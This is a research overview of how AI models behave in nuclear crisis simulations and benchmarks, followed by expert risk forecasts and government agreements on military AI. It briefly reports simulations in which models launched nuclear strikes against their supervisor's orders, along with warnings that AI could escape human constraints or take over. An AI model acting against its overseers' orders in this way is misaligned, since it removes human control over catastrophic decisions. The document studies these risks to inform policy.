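In August 2026 researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, and varied the country that the model was advising. They put every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

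Half of the scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model can recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent of their answers. As in Payne's test, threats were far more common than use, but both were much rarer here.

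A rate of 2 per cent would still matter in a long crisis. Over 31 independent decisions, as many as in one of Payne's games, the chance of at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons would be nearly even:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

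On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser should take them into account. A quarter of the answers they examined for China, for instance, mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

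The other scenarios dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every answer advised states against building a bomb. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time when the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

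Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so the benchmark cannot show whether recommending a nuclear threat 8 per cent of the time is reckless or about what generals would do.

### A launch with no possible reply

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), also published that August, tested whether the language of the question affects the decision. Touchent gave nine models a board game in which two nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha in the tenth and last. By then Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons and Beta has none. A launch destroys Beta and wins the game, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

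Touchent tried three versions, in which Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta or winning easily. In the last version Alpha would win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the launch rates in English and then in Japanese for five of the models:

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
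| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models launched most of the time in every language. Japanese made a difference only for models that hesitated in English, and other languages did not reliably have the same effect. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, even when it was winning easily.

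To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was winning easily, the model launched 93 per cent of the time if it reasoned in English and 37 per cent if it reasoned in Japanese. The language of the prompt mattered much less. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up civilian deaths or moral duty without being asked. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, though the models hardly ever mentioned Hiroshima.

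Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the same games when it was not instructed to reason in English. Adding that instruction, which seems unrelated to nuclear weapons, more than doubled the rate.

### What drives the results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its results varied widely. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but launched at least 93 per cent of the time in Touchent's game. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of the games it played without a deadline and in all of those it played with one. These figures measure different things, but a fixed tendency toward nuclear war is unlikely to account for all of them, so the design of the games must explain much of the difference.

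The model's goal may matter most. Touchent tells the model in the prompt that its leaders expect it to win, and a launch always wins. Two of Payne's deadline scenarios also threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government, so his comparison can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threat, as he partly acknowledges.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests the same conclusion. League and Dawson, who work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players could make any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. These results are tentative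 because there were only a few runs of each version. League and Dawson also can't tell whether their games were calmer than Payne's because the players had no set goals or because they had no fixed list of actions.

The menus of actions given to the models probably affect their choices somewhat. A third of the actions on Payne's ladder were nuclear, as were two of the five in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, and such a list may make nuclear moves seem normal. When the benchmark's models could reject the list, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the scenarios, they proposed 40 alternatives, and only one had a nuclear element.

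Fictional framing makes the results harder to interpret. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game might refuse to launch in reality. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and still saw escalation, but those models are now several generations old.

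Training must matter too, since models behave differently under identical conditions, even when they come from the same company. When Alpha was winning easily, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English games and Claude Opus in none. Payne suspects that human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable enough to deter others.

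If this is right, some of the escalation in these games may come more from repeating learned text than from reasoning. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. They propose running one fixed model through a single crisis a few hundred times, varying whether it gets a menu of actions and whether it is given a goal. This would cost little and could settle much of the argument about what causes the escalation.

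### From player to adviser

In most of these experiments the model's choice took effect at once, as if it commanded the weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects people to mostly keep the final say, but warns that AI could push them towards escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A model that only gives advice can't launch a strike, so the risk in that case is that people follow bad advice.

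People would probably strongly resist a model's recommendation to use nuclear weapons, but they might not resist a recommendation to threaten their use as strongly, because a threat can look cautious. The models in the benchmark recommended threats fairly often. The survey experiment about a war with Iran suggests that a model could also influence the decision just by drafting the list of options.

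Inconsistent advice creates another problem. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 10 per cent of the time in a given situation. An officer who already favours a threat and asks five times has about a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in support:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the officer shows colleagues only that answer, they may take it for an independent opinion. Keeping a record of every query would make it harder to show only one answer.

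Having an objective seemed to cause trouble in League and Dawson's games, and models in military use could have one too, because staff officers normally plan towards an objective that their commander has set. But the officers could tell a model to include ways to end the crisis, and it might suggest a compromise that tired officers had missed. The software that armed forces buy comes with its own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave quite unlike the public version of the same model. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

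These simulations also leave out factual errors by chatbots, which apparently led to the false report about the Chinese ship. The organisers of the games supply the facts, so a model can give reckless advice but has little chance to mislead anyone about what a ship is carrying.

A more direct test would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues list such research as future work.

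## How experts, forecasters and governments judge the risk

None of the main expert surveys gives a probability for a planetary-scale war that AI starts or makes much worse. The nearest figures are experts' estimates for nuclear war from any cause and for AI catastrophes of every kind.

Most of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys specialists alongside "superforecasters", people who did better than others in past forecasting tournaments. Another comes from users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions.

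| Event | Probability | Relation to AI-driven war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | Covers nuclear war from any cause |
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (experts) | May include war, but has no separate figure for it |
| AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Military systems are one of several possible causes |
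| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks do catastrophic harm by 2030 | 21% (experts) | Combines autonomous weapons with malware and biological weapons |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% (worried experts), 0.12% (sceptics) | Covers any route |
| Autonomous drones kill 50 people by 2035 | 75% (Metaculus users) | Excludes war |

### Surveys on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its newest figures in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which describes a survey from May and June 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

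In this survey, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, or over 800 million today. The Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent, would fall well short. The figures therefore leave out many wars that would pass Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths. It is unclear how panellists classified a nuclear war that began with an AI error. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the older dangers as separate from AI.

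The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it is still only a capable assistant. To get a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. With an invented 30 per cent for rapid progress and 70 per cent for slow, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 4.4 per cent:

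(0.30 × 10) + (0.70 × 2) = 4.4

Progress has so far been quick by the panel's standards. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The community behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These results are a reason to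 give the rapid scenario more weight, though they don't show that rapid progress would kill anyone.

The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The causes forecasters named most often were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The strike on the school in Minab killed well over 50 people, so it would pass the threshold on deaths, but people still dispute whether AI caused it. Disputes like this will also make it hard to judge whether such a forecast came true.

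For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks over five years at 21 per cent if nobody took new precautions, and still above 10 per cent with pragmatic precautions.

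These numbers look too high when one combines them. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89 per cent:

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.89

The risks overlap, so the true figure is lower. An AI-designed disease, for instance, could belong under two headings. FRI's panel was also much less alarmed. It gave a 62 per cent chance of an event with just 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies about a 16 per cent chance of an AI disaster of any kind by 2031, less than Saeri and colleagues' experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone. Part of the difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers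 can pull up, while FRI reported medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

### Surveys on nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for FRI. The typical participant spent nine hours on it. Spread evenly over the 21 years to 2045, the experts' 5 per cent is about a quarter of 1 per cent a year:

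1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.0024

This is an estimate of P, the yearly chance of a great war. Multiplying it by the question's minimum of 10 million deaths gives at least 24,000 expected deaths a year, and far more if a famine followed. The superforecasters' answer gives a total about a fifth as large. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, as a quarter of them said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 18.5 per cent or more.

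One part of the survey does isolate a role for AI. Participants considered a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and stop using the riskiest kinds. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. The experts expected a secure crisis hotline linking all nuclear-armed states to cut the chance by 25 per cent.

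That 20 per cent is the closest thing in these surveys to an estimate of how much AI adds to the danger of great war, but it measures only part of the effect. The policy would not address forged videos, cyberattacks or AI used outside nuclear command, and it would not bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The participants also answered in mid-2024, before most of the events and models described above.

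The survey gives some support to worries about false alarms. The median expert saw a 1.3 per cent chance that a state would launch nuclear weapons before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The superforecasters said 0.1 per cent. Both groups would triple their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if such a launch happened, but the median participant would not change that estimate if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts against the fear of transparent oceans, although the participants who expected an effect disagreed about its direction.

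An older set of forecasts concerns whether AI will enter nuclear command in the first place. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked highly rated Metaculus forecasters whether neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command by 2028. The forecasters gave 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. But the question counted only cases that became public by 2038, and this changed the answers a great deal. One forecaster thought China more likely than the United States to do it, at 70 per cent against 60, but much less likely to be found out:

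United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21

China: 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11

The low published figures are therefore partly forecasts of secrecy.

### The drone forecast

Founders Pledge cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75 per cent chance that "slaughterbots" will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. The estimate has varied, and it comes from a small number of forecasters. An earlier snapshot of the question, Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, shows 68 per cent from 53 forecasters, and another Metaculus page, *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), lists it at 80 per cent from 59.

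This forecast is about terrorism, crime or repression, and a million deaths would be 20,000 times as many as fifty. Someone could put its probability at 75 per cent and still think that drones will never cause a global catastrophe. Autonomous killing outside war has also been slower to arrive than some forecasters expected. Founders Pledge earlier cited a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, and none did.

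### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2045 or 2100. As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues asked each participant to predict the median expert's answer and scored those predictions. This rewards participants for knowing what experts think, which helps only if the experts are right.

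Short-term accuracy has also done little to settle whether experts or superforecasters are closer to the truth about catastrophes, on which their estimates often differ by a factor of five or more. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022 and later checked 38 of its questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well.

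The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes discussions among 22 people who disagreed about AI. After the discussions, the worried group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was still more than 160 times the sceptics', so an average of the two would represent almost nobody's view.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In one FRI study, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed how they asked. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but few people have a natural feel for very small probabilities.

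Past surveys don't show how accurate specialists' estimates are. In 2005, 79 specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. None came, but if the estimate was right, there was still an 80 per cent chance of no attack. The surveys are more useful for comparing dangers and policies than for estimating the absolute level of risk.

### Public warnings and their critics

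Some leading AI researchers are far more worried than the median forecaster. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said publicly that he thinks there is a high chance that AI will kill everyone. Neither gave a method that others could check. Their warnings are also about takeover and extinction, which might involve military systems but need not involve a war between states.

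Yasir Atalan, an analyst at CSIS, calls such figures baseless and says that doomsday scenarios lack mechanisms. The word "baseless" is fair for a personal estimate with no stated method, but less fair for the surveys, whose methods anyone can examine. His claim about mechanisms is too sweeping, because RAND's researchers looked for mechanisms of extinction and could not rule out two of them. A false nuclear warning could also cause a catastrophe without any new mechanism. But Atalan is right to ask for mechanisms, since others can test an argument that names each step.

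The journalist Sam Biddle argues in The Intercept that the technology industry, politicians and the press are transfixed by rogue AI, whose route to human extinction remains vague, while few ask the same questions of the Pentagon. The false report about the Chinese ship arose under direct human supervision, without a rogue AI. Biddle is right that the nearer danger gets less attention, but addressing one danger doesn't have to mean neglecting the other. Better checks on what AI produces and reliable ways to switch it off would help against both.

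Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, waste and premature use. The "normal technology" view is that AI is powerful but manageable, and the danger is that fallible institutions will trust it too much. The "autonomous power" view is that today's systems may lead to machines that people can't control. Christiano and Hubinger are closest to the third view, and Biddle's argument fits the second. The federation advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it would arrive in time. Accidents and near misses already provide some evidence about military misuse, but clear evidence of an AI takeover might come too late to use.

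Two annual assessments describe military AI as a serious danger but don't estimate its probability. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its statement listed the spread of AI through the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces among the dangers. The clock symbolizes the editors' concern, and its seconds can't be converted into a probability of war. It stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before anyone reset it. In the Global Challenges Foundation's annual report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) calls AI in nuclear command the gravest of the military dangers. This is one specialist's ranking, but it is consistent with the nuclear experts' view that limits on AI in nuclear command would reduce the risk.

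### What governments have agreed to

The clearest commitment by great powers came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge notes that the same position entered American law a few weeks later. The charity helped pay for unofficial talks between the two countries before the statement, so it has a reason to stress the statement's importance. The statement includes no way to check that either side complies.

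In late 2025, other countries tried to make human control a common standard through a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolution passed, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Both say that people will make the decision to launch, so their votes are better evidence that they object to outside scrutiny of their nuclear forces than that they plan to automate a launch.

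Broader UN resolutions have passed easily. Garcia reports that 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and that one on military AI passed by 165 votes to two in 2024. Such resolutions aren't binding, which makes them easy for governments to support.

Major powers' support for declarations on military AI has weakened as the commitments have become more detailed. Governments have held summits on the responsible use of military AI since 2023. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, recounts that China endorsed the first declaration but not the second, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, supported in 2024. The third was also voluntary, but it was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed it in February 2026, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel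 all refused.

In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, The Science Diplomat reported. The talks work by consensus, so no major power blocked the decision. But the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. On Metaculus, 48 forecasters put the chance that the United States signs a ban before 2031 at 5 per cent.

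The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims to have the command operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop. In February, the Pentagon also showed how much it values freedom of action. Anthropic would not license its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Although Anthropic was then the only AI company with access to classified American networks, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, barred it from military business and signed a deal with OpenAI the same day.

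China, too, has warned about AI while developing it for war. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced AI already shows signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Yet Hiebert cites research on Chinese military purchasing that found prototypes of AI to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The essay may reflect real concern, a wish to lead in setting international rules, or both.

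### Why limits on nuclear launch are easier to accept

Leaders want to make the decision to launch nuclear weapons themselves, so a government gives up very little by promising to keep people in charge of it. It would give up much more by making the same promise about drones, because armies want drones that keep working when jammed and need fewer pilots.

A rival would also gain more by cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons than on a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. If China secretly automated nuclear launch while the United States kept its word, the world would be more dangerous, but China would gain no advantage in battle, and the United States could still strike back. If China secretly broke a ban on autonomous weapons, American forces that had obeyed it might lose a war. Inspectors would struggle to catch the cheating, because a software update can remove a drone's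 need for a pilot without changing how it looks.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governments tend to control a technology once societies recognise how terrible its effects could be, as with nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made the mistake, whereas autonomous weapons mostly kill other people's soldiers and civilians. But fear is only part of the explanation. Biological weapons were easier to give up because many armed forces doubted they would be very useful, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty.

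A government can believe that everyone would be better off with limits on autonomous weapons and still refuse to go first. Its refusal doesn't show that it thinks the weapons are safe, only that it fears falling behind more than it fears them. The nuclear pledge is similarly weak evidence of concern, because the two governments gave up nothing they wanted.

A better test is whether governments will accept limits that require them to give something up, such as keeping risky AI out of the systems that warn of an attack or plan a response. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how likely five nuclear powers were to adopt this policy within a few years. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 9 per cent.
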